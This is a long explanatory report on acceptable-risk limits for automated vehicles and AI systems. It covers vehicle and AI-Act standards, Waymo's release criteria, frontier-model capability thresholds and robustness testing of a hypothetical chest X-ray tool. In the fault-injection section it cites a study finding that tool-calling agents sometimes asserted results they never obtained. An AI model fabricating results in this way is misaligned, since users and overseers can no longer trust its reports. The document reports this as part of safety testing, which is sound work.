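The phrase "unreasonable risk" comes from ISO 26262, an international standard on malfunctions in the electrical and electronic systems of road vehicles. The standard defines it as risk that is unacceptable in a certain context "according to valid societal moral concepts". It does not specify whose moral concepts are valid or how an engineer could find out.

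Under ISO 26262, engineers rate each dangerous event for how severe the injury could be, how often the car is in a situation where it could happen, and how easily the driver could prevent it. The three ratings determine how rigorously the company must develop the part involved. *Risk Management Core* (Salem, Kirschbaum and colleagues, 2024) points out that the standard does not state what level of risk these ratings assume to be acceptable, or how much each safety measure reduces it. Leaving this unstated worked for ordinary cars because a human driver could usually take over, but a driverless car has no driver to do so.

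A second standard, ISO 21448, extends the definition to hazards that arise when nothing is broken. The designers may have failed to specify what the car should do in some situation, or the technology may be limited, as when a working camera cannot see into a low sun. Most of the X-ray tool's misses would be of this kind.

Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, note that ISO 26262 does not explicitly require a company to add up the risks from separate hazards. Suppose a car has 200 hazards and each causes one serious injury per 100 million hours of driving. Each hazard may look acceptable, but together they cause one serious injury per 500,000 hours. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles, strongly recommends adding up the risks.

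ISO 21448 also distinguishes the risk limit, which it calls an "acceptance criterion", from the "validation target", a value that a company uses to argue that it has met the limit. For example, the limit might be one serious injury per 10 million kilometres, and the target a maximum number of near-collisions in a simulation. Meeting the target supports this argument only if near-collisions in the simulation are a good guide to injuries on the road.

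### Four kinds of limit

The simplest limit is an absolute rate. Myers and Saigol (2020), in *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems*, proposed that regulators set a maximum rate for each level of severity and apply it to each type of driving situation. Suppose another car cuts in sharply once every 10 hours, and 2 in a million of these cut-ins lead to a serious injury. The rate is 0.1 × 0.000002 per hour, or 2 serious injuries per 10 million hours. If the limit is 1 per 10 million hours, the automated car fails.

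A risk limit needs a justification. Railway engineers use a method called *minimum endogenous mortality*, which starts from the death rate of the age group least likely to die. That group is older children and young teenagers, who die at a rate of about 2 in 10,000 a year. Under this method, a new transport system may add no more than a twentieth of that rate, or 1 in 100,000, to anyone's yearly risk of death.

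A rate per hour also does not limit total harm. EU Regulation 2022/1426 on fully automated vehicles suggests one death per 10 million hours of operation as an indicative figure. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) reports a forecast of up to three million robotaxis by 2035. If each drove 4,000 hours a year, they could kill 1,200 people a year without exceeding that rate.

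Another option is to require a new system to be "at least as good as" the one it replaces. *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (Cieslik, Expósito Jiménez and colleagues, 2023) lists this among the limits that other industries use, under its French railway abbreviation, GAMAB. This limit avoids having to justify a number, but it carries over whatever level of danger people have tolerated so far. It also requires a comparable older system, and there was no earlier generation of driverless cars.

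Carmakers tend to compare their systems with human drivers. In 2017 a German government ethics commission concluded that authorities should license automated driving only if it promises to do less harm than human driving, which it called a "positive balance of risks", but it did not say how much less. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) lists suggestions ranging from 10% safer than human drivers, which two researchers thought enough to justify deployment, to 100 times safer, which another study found the public would broadly accept.

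The choice of which human drivers to compare a system with matters as much as the margin. In Pennsylvania, the death rate per mile is about five times higher on the most dangerous type of road than on the safest. A robotaxi that drives only on safe roads in good weather could therefore beat the state average and still be less safe than human drivers on the same roads in the same weather.

The comparison can also credit the software with safety that comes from other equipment. Suppose a company fits its cars with automatic emergency braking, which prevents many crashes, and then adds self-driving software that causes a few. The cars may still be safer than the average car on the road, which is older and lacks automatic braking, but they would be even safer with a human driving. Koopman and Widen call this a "risk subsidy".

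The strictest of these human comparisons is usually with a competent and careful driver. The average crash rate includes crashes by people who were drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. About 30% of US road deaths involve a drunk driver, so excluding them makes the standard considerably harder to meet. But nobody collects crash statistics for careful drivers, so someone has to construct the benchmark.

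Unlike ALARP, none of these limits requires a company that meets it to adopt further precautions, even cheap ones.

### What the driving regulations require

UN Regulation 157 covers systems that drive a car in its lane on motorways and ask the driver to take over when necessary. EU Regulation 2022/1426 covers vehicles that need no driver. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025) found that both define unreasonable risk as an overall level of risk higher than that of "a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle". Under this definition, even a small increase over the risk of such a vehicle is unreasonable.

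Regulation 157 also forbids collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. It includes a mathematical model of a careful driver, which Japan proposed, to show which collisions are preventable. When another car cuts in, the model driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the danger and another 0.75 seconds to start braking hard. At 60 kilometres per hour, the car travels about 19 metres in those 1.15 seconds. If the model driver would have avoided the crash, the automated system must avoid it too.

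Using a reference driver in this way gives engineers a clear test, but Myers and Saigol saw two problems with it. First, the regulator has to design a driving algorithm and check that it is sound, which is difficult. Second, if a system has to match the reference in every situation, developers may have to copy it, even if a different way of driving would be safer overall.

The EU regulation leaves more to the manufacturer, which "shall define the acceptance criteria" for residual risk. The figure of one death per 10 million hours is only an example, and a manufacturer can use another measure if it shows that the result is free of unreasonable risk.

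Nolte and colleagues found several weaknesses in the two regulations:

- Neither defines "risk" or "safety", although both define "unreasonable risk".
- Neither says clearly which harms count. The EU text mostly implies death and injury, but it is uncertain how a manufacturer should treat, for example, a robotaxi that blocks traffic.
- Regulation 157 does not tie the comparison with a human driver to the conditions in which the system will operate.
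- The EU's definition of "functional safety" leaves out the words "electric/electronic", so read literally it covers malfunctions of every kind.

They still considered both regulations fairly consistent, and were more critical of Germany's. One German provision requires an automated vehicle to add no significant danger beyond the normal risk of local traffic, while another requires evidence that it is safer than human-driven vehicles. A third requires the authorities to revoke a permit if danger to life "cannot be ruled out", which no vehicle on a public road could satisfy. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act did best in the review. It requires safety principles under which vehicles will be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and it also treats traffic offences and inconvenience to the public as problems.

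In June 2026 the UN's vehicle regulation forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless vehicles. Manufacturers must have an audited safety management system and show that their automated driving system poses no unreasonable risk, according to UN News (2026). Autonomous Vehicle International reports that the system must also perform at least as well as a competent human driver. The Straits Times gives January 2027 as the start date, while Autonomous Vehicle International gives about a month after adoption. The dates may differ because the forum considered two legal instruments, a UN regulation and a global technical regulation.

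The January 2026 draft treated freedom from unreasonable risk and the comparison with a human driver as separate requirements, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. Under that wording, a vehicle could match a careful driver overall and still fail because of one dangerous flaw. It is harder to argue that such a vehicle fails under Regulation 157, where unreasonable risk means more risk than a careful driver poses.

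The new rules leave open how to measure a careful driver. Japan's representative told the forum in March that the drafts relied more on management systems, safety cases and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs, which tracks vehicle regulation. In May the UK proposed guidance under which each manufacturer would explain how it applies the standard. The proposal would allow either a model driver or a set of required behaviours, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026). Two manufacturers could therefore meet the same regulation with different limits. Delegates were still revising the guidance in September.

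### Waymo's release criteria

Waymo, which runs robotaxis in several American cities, has published more than most companies about how it decides whether a system is safe enough. Its paper *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) divides hazards into three groups, each of which needs its own limits: those from the vehicle's design, such as a blind spot; those from its driving, such as passing too close to a cyclist; and those from running the service, such as a stranger getting into a car.

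Two years later, Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, listed twelve criteria that Waymo checks before it releases a new version of its system. Some compare the system with humans. Waymo predicts crashes per million miles at each level of severity and compares them with an adjusted human rate. It also simulates conflicts that other road users start, and compares the system with a model of a driver who is unimpaired and watching the road. Other criteria cover:

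- traffic rules
- cybersecurity
- behaviour near pedestrians and cyclists
- rare situations that could cause severe injuries
- stops that block other vehicles

Several are about process, such as whether engineers have finished the planned safety analyses and resolved known faults.

Waymo sets or reconfirms the target for each criterion before each round of evaluation. The experts responsible for each method propose targets, a committee of senior managers reviews them, and a Safety Board approves them. The same board later decides on the release and can restrict it, for instance by excluding dense fog, starting with a few cars, or capping the number of miles in each city, which limits total harm in a way that a rate alone does not.

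However, the paper contains no numerical targets. Favarò and colleagues argue that industry and regulators first need to agree on what to measure. The board also weighs the twelve results together instead of combining them into a single score. No criterion formally outranks the others, and one poor result seldom decides whether a version is released, although single events have blocked releases in the past. This flexibility makes sense for a complicated system, but it weakens the limit. If a version narrowly misses its target for cyclists and does well on everything else, an outsider cannot tell from the paper whether Waymo would release it.

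Waymo chooses the targets, measures the results and makes the decision itself, though it has an internal team, separate from the people who run the tests, to challenge its reasoning. Waymo (2025) acknowledges that the industry has no consensus on how companies should show that they are ready.

### When a better average hides a problem

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has argued for years that beating human drivers on average is necessary but not enough. In *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, he imagines that automated cars cut US road deaths from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but that every victim is a child on a school crossing, hit by a speeding car that ran a red light. Hardly anyone would accept that result, even though the average would be much better.

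The cars in this example behave in a way that would be negligent in a human driver, and they also move the risk onto a particular group. Either objection can apply without the other, as when a cautious car that breaks no rules is poor at detecting people in wheelchairs.

The example is deliberately extreme, but Koopman and Widen also describe real incidents. In San Francisco, a robotaxi hit a pedestrian and stopped, then lost track of the person and pulled over with the person trapped underneath. The city's fire department reported 74 cases of robotaxis getting in its way, 11 of them in or near the Tenderloin, a small, poor district. No one proved these delays injured anybody, so a comparison of injury rates would not include them.

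Koopman also criticises how American regulators apply "unreasonable risk", and in the 2025 talk *Quick Look At Redefining Safety* summed up the standard as "not dangerous enough to be recalled". Regulators usually order a recall when they can link crashes to a specific defect. If a fleet of automated cars drove like average 18-year-olds, it might crash more than other cars without any defect a regulator could identify. That fleet would fail Regulation 157, because the regulation compares the overall level of risk.

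His solution is to set several limits and require a system to meet all of them, so that a very good result on one cannot make up for failing another. The limits include a crash rate no worse than that of comparable human drivers, no substantial increase in risk for any identifiable group, no unjustified breaches of traffic rules, and no behaviour that would be negligent in a human.

Under this approach, if a system would save 1,000 lives a year but fails one limit, people it would have saved will die while the company fixes it. A system can also fail a limit by chance. If a company checks 20 groups of road users, and an equally safe system has a 5% chance of looking worse for each group through bad luck, the chance that it looks worse for at least one group is about 64%. This does not defeat Koopman's argument, but it means a company should decide in advance which groups to check and how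 large an increase in risk is unacceptable. Otherwise critics can pick out a group that did badly, and the company can dismiss the result as chance.

### Limits for frontier models

A carmaker can compare its system with a century of crash statistics, but there are none for chatbots that help someone make a biological weapon, and a developer cannot wait for them. Developers of the most powerful models have therefore mostly set *capability thresholds*, which are limits on what a model can do. They describe a severe harm, work out what help an attacker would need from a model, and test whether the model can provide it. If it can, they must add safeguards or withhold the model.

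Anthropic's policy in 2025 set a threshold for models that could significantly help people with a basic technical education make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 that May, it had not established that the model had crossed the threshold, but it applied the stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule this out.

OpenAI's framework of April 2025 had a similar threshold for biological and chemical weapons, and it measured a model's help against the tools available in 2021. The fixed date matters because if each developer compared its new model only with those already on sale, each release might add just a little risk, and the total could become large without anyone crossing a limit. But the framework also allowed OpenAI to relax its requirements, under certain conditions, if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable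 safeguards.

The risk from a model depends on its capabilities, but also on how many people would try to misuse it, whether its safeguards would stop them, and what else they would need, such as laboratory equipment. Capability thresholds are useful because developers can test capabilities but can only guess at most of the other factors. Setting a threshold still involves a judgement about acceptable risk, but developers usually do not express it as a probability of harm.

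The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, makes this approach more systematic. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to define measurable "tiers" of model capability for each main systemic risk, including at least one tier higher than the model has reached. They must explain how they use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and may go ahead with a model only if its risks are acceptable. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and Meta refused.

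The code also requires a *safety margin*. Suppose a developer decides that a model is too dangerous if it helps novices complete 50% of the steps in a simulated weapons project. Its tests may underestimate what the model can do, users may find better ways to prompt it, and some safeguards may fail. With a margin of 15 percentage points, the developer would act at 35%. The code lists these kinds of uncertainty but does not set the size of the margin or the tiers, so two companies can sign it and accept quite different risks.

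California legislators tried to set an outer limit in law with SB 1047, which they passed in August 2024. The bill would have barred developers from releasing a powerful model if there was "an unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. Critical harms included mass casualties from weapons, and at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Developers would also have had to take "reasonable care" to prevent such risks. Legislators borrowed that phrase from negligence law, and it replaced a stricter demand for "reasonable assurance".

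Critics complained that developers could not know in advance what a court would consider unreasonable. Supporters replied that other industries face the same uncertainty. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, mainly because it covered models based on their size and cost rather than the risks of their uses.

The original version of New York's RAISE Act had a similar ban. It defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, caused by certain weapons or by a model acting with little human involvement. The final version dropped the ban and adopted California's definition of catastrophic risk, which refers to a "foreseeable and material risk".

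The change from "unreasonable" to "material" affects who decides how much risk is acceptable. Under the original bill, a court could have decided that a model was too dangerous to release. The final law requires the developer's safety plan to address material risks, but lets the developer decide how much of that risk to accept.

### A risk limit for the X-ray tool

ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, requires a manufacturer to set its criteria for acceptable risk in advance but does not specify those criteria. The X-ray tool's maker and the hospital could use any of the limits carmakers use.

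Before the hospital bought the tool, the staff who took the X-rays picked out the urgent ones by eye. Suppose they would miss 80 of the 1,000 collapsed lungs in a year, compared with the tool's 50. Of these 1,000 cases, 100 are on bedside X-rays, which staff take with a mobile machine because the patient is too ill to move. The tool misses 20 of these 100, and the staff would miss 12. Of the other 900, the tool misses 30 and the staff would miss 68.

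The tool misses fewer cases than the staff overall, but more among the sickest patients. This matters even more if a miss is more dangerous for them. Suppose 8 in 100 missed bedside cases end in serious harm, but only 1 in 75 of the others. The tool's 50 misses would still cause 2 serious harms a year (the average of 1 in 25), with 1.6 among bedside patients and 0.4 among the rest. The staff would miss 30 more cases but cause slightly fewer serious harms, about 1.87 a year, with 0.96 among bedside patients and 0.91 among the rest.

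The table applies five possible limits. The maximum of 2.5 harms and the careful doctor, who would miss 45 cases, are also invented.

| Limit | Maximum | Tool sorts all scans | Staff sort bedside scans, tool sorts the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute rate | 2.5 serious harms a year | 2: pass | 1.36: pass |
| At least as good as the old system | 80 misses | 50: pass | 42: pass |
| Less harm than unaided staff | Below 1.87 serious harms a year | 2: fail | 1.36: pass |
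| Competent and careful doctor | 45 misses | 50: fail | 42: pass |
| No group worse off | 12 misses on bedside scans | 20: fail | 12: pass |

If the maker chose a limit after testing, it could pick one of the first two and release the tool for every scan, but it would have to change something if it had already committed to all five. It could retrain the model on more bedside scans, though the quickest solution is to have staff keep sorting those scans, as in the last column. This is the same kind of restriction as Waymo's exclusion of dense fog.

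The restriction works only if the software can recognise a bedside scan. Mobile machines normally label their images, but some labels will be missing or wrong. If the software sent half the bedside scans to the tool by mistake, and these were typical of bedside scans, the misses on bedside scans would rise from 12 to 16 and the tool would fail the last limit again. The maker therefore also needs to set a maximum error rate for the labels before testing them.

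## Specifying and testing robustness to ordinary change

A tool that meets its risk limit at release can become unsafe when something around it changes. For example, a hospital may buy a new scanner, its patients may get older on average, or an update may alter the format of its image files. These changes aren't intended to cause harm, unlike the attacks that Article 15(5) of the AI Act covers. The maker can list many of them in advance and measure how much performance the tool loses under each.

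### What Article 15 requires

The official text, in the European Commission's *Article 15*, requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle (Article 15(1)). They must also be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults or inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, particularly those caused by interaction with people or other systems (Article 15(4)).

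These two paragraphs differ in strictness. The word "appropriate" limits what a provider must achieve, and the European Commission's *Recital 74* ties that limit to the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. "As resilient as possible" has no such limit on its face. It raises the same problem as "as far as possible" in the Commission's original Article 9.

The Act does not define robustness. Article 15(4) lists possible causes of problems but does not specify how far performance may fall before a system stops being robust.

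The Act also regulates whole systems, whereas most robustness tests measure models. In the X-ray tool, the model is the trained network that gives each image a score. The system also includes the software that receives the images, the threshold score for flagging an image, and the queue that doctors see. As in the earlier scanner example, the system may still work when the model does badly. The system can also fail when the model works perfectly, for example if the software discards files that a new scanner labels differently.

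The Act also provides no measure of "consistent" performance. Suppose the X-ray tool detects 95% of collapsed lungs every month, while a rival detects 99% in summer and 91% in winter. Both may average 95% over the year. The rival is less consistent in the ordinary sense, but Article 15 doesn't specify whether an eight-point swing is too much. The legislators knew that measures were missing, since Article 15(2) requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

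### A specification in four parts

Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, argue that "robust" means little until the provider has specified "robustness of what" and "robustness to what". "Robustness of what" is the aspect of performance that must stay stable. "Robustness to what" is the set of changes, or *perturbations*, that the system must withstand. They add that the answers depend on where the system operates and how much deviation is tolerable there. A provider can therefore turn the legal duty into a specification with four parts:

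| Part | X-ray tool |
|---|---|
| What must stay stable | Share of collapsed lungs that the tool flags, with no more than 6,000 flagged images a year |
| Perturbations | New scanner, software update, poorly exposed image, different mix of patients |
| Operating conditions | Chest X-rays of adults, from digital scanners, standing or in bed |
| Permitted loss | Two percentage points |

As a formula, the requirement is

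M(normal) − M(p) ≤ d, for every perturbation p on the list

M is the chosen measure of performance and d is the permitted loss. M(normal) is the result under reference conditions and M(p) is the result under perturbation p, both within the operating conditions. For the X-ray tool, M(normal) is 95% and d is two points, so the detection rate must stay at or above 93%. Because the condition must hold "for every" perturbation, the maker cannot average a bad result on one scanner with good results on nine others.

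The right measure depends on which errors matter. Tamponi and colleagues contrast a video filter for children, which should block some harmless videos if that keeps out the harmful ones, with a system for spotting shoplifters, whose owner may accept false alarms. The X-ray tool needs a cap on flagged images because it could otherwise keep its detection rate stable by flagging everything. Success rates can also miss substantial losses in efficiency, as *AgentPerturb* (2026) found when it tested ten models as AI agents in noisy conditions.

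A provider's promise that its system will perform well covers only the system's intended operating conditions. A draft standard on neural networks from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2025) gives the example of speech recognition for the German spoken in Germany. The provider may want to know how the system handles both background noise and Austrian German, but only the test with background noise falls within the intended conditions.

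Even a different mix of familiar inputs can breach the limit. The X-ray tool misses 1 in 5 collapsed lungs on bedside X-rays but only 1 in 30 on other X-rays. If the hospital enlarges its intensive care unit and bedside cases rise to 300 of the 1,000, the tool will miss about 83 and its detection rate will fall by 3.3 points to 91.7%, although neither the software nor the scanner has changed.

The maker should set the permitted loss using the risk limit. At 93% detection, the tool would miss 70 collapsed lungs a year and, at the usual rate of one serious harm per 25 misses, cause 2.8 serious harms. That exceeds the absolute limit of 2.5 a year in the earlier example. A two-point loss can stay within that limit only if it affects just some of the scans. If it affected half of them, the tool would miss 60 collapsed lungs and cause 2.4 serious harms. If the loss affected all scans, the maker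 could permit only 1.25 points.

A limit on performance loss alone also favours systems that start badly. A tool that falls from 70% to 69% would pass, while one that falls from 99% to 96% would fail. The specification therefore also needs a minimum performance level. This stops the maker from letting performance drop two points with each update and resetting the baseline each time.

Finally, the specification must distinguish percentage points from percentages. *Prompt PerturbAItions* (2026) found that random changes to the wording of a prompt reduced accuracy by a relative 6.87% for GPT-5-nano and 22.30% for a Gemini model. From a baseline of 80%, a relative fall of 22.30% would be about 18 percentage points.

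### Tests at new hospitals

The most direct test of a medical tool is to run it at hospitals whose images were not used to develop it. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained two kinds of neural network on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They tested both on 21,834 other NIH images, 720 from Stanford Hospital and 3,000 from two hospitals in Hanoi.

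AUROC measures how well a network ranks images. It is the chance that a random image with a disease gets a higher score than a random image without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. For one network, a DenseNet, the average AUROC over the diseases labelled at both sites fell only from 0.857 at the NIH to 0.824 at Stanford. Over a slightly different set of diseases, it rose from 0.829 at the NIH to 0.893 in Hanoi.

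But a tool has to decide which images to flag as well as rank them. Chapagai and colleagues had chosen the threshold scores on NIH images, and these often worked badly elsewhere:

| Condition and network | Detected at the NIH | Detected at the new site |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid in the lungs, DenseNet | 42.4% | 0.8% (Stanford) |
| Enlarged heart, DenseNet | 40.9% | 13.6% (Stanford) |
| Airless lung tissue, vision transformer | 49.5% | 70.0% (Stanford) |
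| Lung scarring, vision transformer | 20.2% | 44.7% (Hanoi) |

The DenseNet found about 1 of the 121 Stanford cases of fluid in the lungs, even though it still generally scored images with fluid higher than images without it. A maker that reported only the AUROC, which measures this ranking, would have missed the problem. A new decision threshold might fix much of it, whereas poor ranking usually requires retraining.

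The study cannot show which change caused the losses. The Stanford patients were probably older and more of them had the type of X-ray common for patients in bed, though the hospital had recorded this for only some of the images. The labels also differed, because software extracted the NIH labels from written reports, while radiologists agreed on the labels for the other sites. The study is also weak evidence about collapsed lungs, the condition that matters for the X-ray tool, because there were only 16 in the Stanford images and 18 in the Hanoi images.

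*Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reported similar failures when models moved between public image collections. One network trained on the NIH collection detected only 0.1% of cases in the MIMIC-CXR collection, while other networks flagged nearly everything. The drop in performance depended more on the pair of collections than on the type of network, so a good result at one new hospital is limited evidence about performance at another.

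Commercial products can do better. In *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system*, Basar, Seker and colleagues (2026) tested hChestXR at its default threshold on 940 adults at four hospitals in Turkey and Bulgaria, with scanners from four manufacturers. It detected 90% of the collapsed lungs and correctly cleared 98% of the patients without one.

However, the study included only 21 collapsed lungs, so the 95% confidence interval for detection ran from 71% to 97%. Both 95% and 88% lie inside that interval, so a test of this size could not show whether the hypothetical X-ray tool's detection rate had fallen by seven points. The study also included only patients who had a CT scan, and they may differ from ordinary X-ray patients.

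### Simulated changes and stress cases

Moving a system to a new hospital changes many things at once. In a simulation, the tester can change one thing at a time, such as by adding noise to an image, and compare the results for the same patient. The change has to be realistic, and the tester has to know whether it should alter the correct answer.

*Reconstruction Interval Z-Phase Dependence of AI Detection Sensitivity* (2026) examined how AI detection of small lung lumps in CT scans depends on where the lump falls relative to the slices that make up the scan. A lump may fall in the middle of a slice or across the boundary between two. With slices 5 millimetres apart, detection varied by up to 17.6 percentage points depending on the lump's position, which was more than the average loss from using widely spaced slices. Since the position is effectively random for each patient, a hospital could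 follow its scanning protocol exactly and never notice the effect.

Testers often add typing errors to the text they give language models. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested 41 models on sorting users' requests into categories, using 500 examples and four kinds of change to the text. Among the 28 models that did reasonably well on clean text, swapping adjacent words lowered accuracy by an average of 2.2 percentage points and at most 6.4. A buyer who chose by accuracy on clean text alone would have picked Qwen2-7B-Instruct, which lost nearly nine times as much accuracy from typing errors as its successor, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

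In the same tests, changing the text to lower case caused exactly zero performance loss in all 28 models. A result this uniform suggests that the examples were already in lower case and the test left them unchanged. Testers should check that a perturbation alters the input before they count zero loss as evidence of robustness.

A robustness test can also go wrong by changing the input in a way that changes the correct answer. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), describes a test for a system that detects false reports. The provider randomly changes 5% of the words in each report and checks whether the classification stays the same. That works for most words, but if the change removes the word "not", a good system might have to give a different answer.

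*Stress cases* are real examples that a tester selects because the model is likely to get them wrong. A well-known problem with tools that detect collapsed lungs is that the model can learn to recognise the chest drain, a tube doctors insert to treat the condition, instead of the collapsed lung. It would then do well on patients already being treated but miss untreated patients, who are the ones the tool is for.

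*From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026) describes a model whose developers worked on this problem. The share of its false alarms that came from images with drains fell from 40% to 19%, close to the 16% expected if drains had no influence. But the model still detected only about 60% of collapsed lungs, so removing the misleading cue did not make it a good detector. The maker of the X-ray tool should therefore test it separately on images of collapsed lungs without drains and images of drains without collapsed lungs.

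### Fault injection

AI agents depend on other software that sometimes fails, such as databases and search tools. In *fault injection*, testers deliberately cause these failures and compare the results with those from runs in which the software works.

Iannillo and Owotogbe (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, used software placed between agents and their tools to make the tools fail briefly, intermittently or permanently. They ran 1,350 trials with two open-weight models, three kinds of agent software and three fault conditions. Faults reduced the average score for completing a task from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10, a loss of 60%. The larger model had about six times as many parameters as the smaller one but lost at least as large a share of its score. The larger model still completed 91.1% of its runs under faults, so a tester who looked only at the completion rate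 would have missed most of the damage.

Most of these faults were permanent, so the 60% reflects a severe stress test rather than everyday use. Both models are also well behind today's best, which may cope better. If a database is permanently unavailable, even a perfect agent cannot complete a task that depends on it, and should report the failure instead of inventing an answer.

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) tested agents with eight tools, nine types of fault and 30 tasks that each had an alternative route to the answer. Agents sometimes asserted specific results they had never obtained. How they failed depended more on the type of fault than on the choice of model, so a provider cannot rely on a better model to solve the problem.

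The experiment also showed that the scoring method affects how closely judges agree. When two AI judges sorted the agents' behaviour into categories, their agreement was 0.58 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.91 when they compared the agents' answers with the known correct ones.

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) tests each stage of recovery separately. The experimenters inject one fault at a chosen step, then record whether the agent treats the result as a problem, whether it tries something different, and whether it ends up where it would have without the fault. They also compare two fault-free runs, because agents vary from run to run and a tester could mistake that variation for an effect of the fault.

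Faults can combine in ways that separate tests do not predict. *ToolRobustBench* (2026) ran 15,456 tests with one family of perturbation each, plus a selection that mixed families. Performance dropped sharply even for agents that usually succeeded without perturbations, and the more damaging perturbation in a mixture was not enough to predict the result.

The maker of the X-ray tool can use the same method, even though the tool is not an agent. It can cut the network connection during a transfer, send a half-empty image or send the same image twice. If the software treats an unreadable image as one without a collapsed lung, the patient goes into the ordinary queue and nobody notices the failure. The software should instead show a person the image with a visible warning.

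### Redundancy and safe fallback

Article 15(4) lets providers achieve robustness through technical redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans. Recital 75 gives the example of a mechanism that safely interrupts a system when it meets an anomaly or operates outside its predetermined boundaries. AESIA recommends that the system first alert the people responsible and shut down automatically if they do not respond within a safe time.

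A backup helps only against failures it does not share. A second server keeps the X-ray tool running if the first one breaks, but if it runs a copy of the same model, it will misread a new scanner's images in the same way. If two different models each missed 12% of collapsed lungs and their mistakes were independent, both would miss only 1.4% of them. Models trained on the same images tend to make the same mistakes, so the maker has to measure how often both miss the same case.

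A fallback also needs a reliable trigger. Some makers show doctors a heatmap of the parts of an image that most influenced the model, hoping they will notice when the model relies on the wrong part. Chapagai and colleagues tested whether heatmaps could identify wrong decisions at a new hospital. Adding a heatmap score to measures of the model's confidence raised the AUROC for detecting errors by at most 0.011.

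In Hanoi, 56.6% of the DenseNet's flags were wrong. Keeping only the half with the highest confidence reduced this to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the most plausible heatmaps reduced it to 50.3%. Confidence was the better trigger, but about two in five of the remaining flags were still wrong. The maker of the X-ray tool should therefore test the trigger separately, by counting how many unfamiliar images it catches and how often it interrupts the tool unnecessarily.

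### Feedback loops

Article 15(4) also covers systems that continue to learn after release. Their providers must eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence future inputs. AESIA applies this requirement both to systems that learn automatically and to those with scheduled updates based on new data or users' feedback.

Suppose the X-ray tool's maker retrains the model each year on the hospital's records. Of the 50 collapsed lungs the tool misses, doctors only glance at the scans for 10 and record them as normal. The next version then learns from those 10 scans to classify the collapsed lungs that are hardest to detect as healthy.

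The hospital's figures would also improve, because its records now show 990 collapsed lungs, of which the tool flagged 950. The detection rate therefore appears to be 96% when it is really 95%. If doctors read the images less carefully, the apparent rate would rise further. To detect the loop, the maker needs labels that do not depend on the tool's output, such as those from doctors who read a random sample of images without seeing whether the tool flagged them. The maker should also test every new version on the same set of older images.

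### What ISO/IEC 24029 covers

ISO/IEC 24029 is the main series of international standards on testing the robustness of neural networks. Part 1, a technical report from ISO (2021), surveys existing methods. Part 2, from ISO (2023), covers *formal methods*, which are mathematical techniques for checking whether a network's output stays within limits for a whole range of inputs. The result can be a proof, a counterexample or no conclusion. A maker might prove that brightening a particular image by up to 5% would not change the tool's decision, but it could not easily describe "a new scanner" in mathematical terms.

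Part 3, on statistical methods, is closest to the tests described above. ISO lists it as a draft on which voting has closed. Under the draft, the provider must define the domain of use and the perturbations, and set and justify a threshold before the assessment. If a perturbation lowers performance by less than the threshold, the network counts as robust to it. The provider must test perturbations separately where possible, and also in meaningful combinations.

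The draft also covers the period after release. The provider should check whether moving the network to different hardware changes its results, since a chip that rounds numbers differently can alter a score. While the network is in use, the provider must regularly collect representative data and apply the original thresholds to it. If the network keeps learning, the provider must test each update on the old and new data.

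Part 3 contains no numerical limits, so a provider could follow every step and still permit a loss of 20 points, as long as it wrote down a justification. The draft defines robustness as maintaining performance "under any circumstances", which no system can do. It also applies only to neural networks and concentrates on the model, although it accepts that handing control to a person can achieve robustness.

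Tamponi and colleagues think general standards like these leave providers too much room for arbitrary choices. They propose adding standards for each field that list relevant perturbations, and a public collection of test methods that providers could help update. They illustrate the need for this with two medical image classifiers. Researchers tested a kidney cancer classifier against deliberate manipulation of its images and a tuberculosis classifier by moving it from Chinese to American X-rays, and neither test would have revealed much about the other risk.

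*Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, acknowledges that a standard may not be able to prescribe how to measure robustness for every system. It expects general standards to set criteria for choosing the measures and test conditions instead. This is reasonable for choosing tests, but it lets the provider decide how much performance a system may lose, and the provider has an interest in setting that limit high.

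### The new scanner

Suppose the hospital replaces its scanners. Before the tool sorts any of the new images, its maker runs it alongside the existing process without letting its output affect the queue. Radiologists label the images without seeing that output. The tool detects 88% of the collapsed lungs, compared with 95% on the old scanners.

| | Old scanners | Permitted loss | New scanners |
|---|---|---|---|
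| Detection rate | 95% | 93% | 88% |
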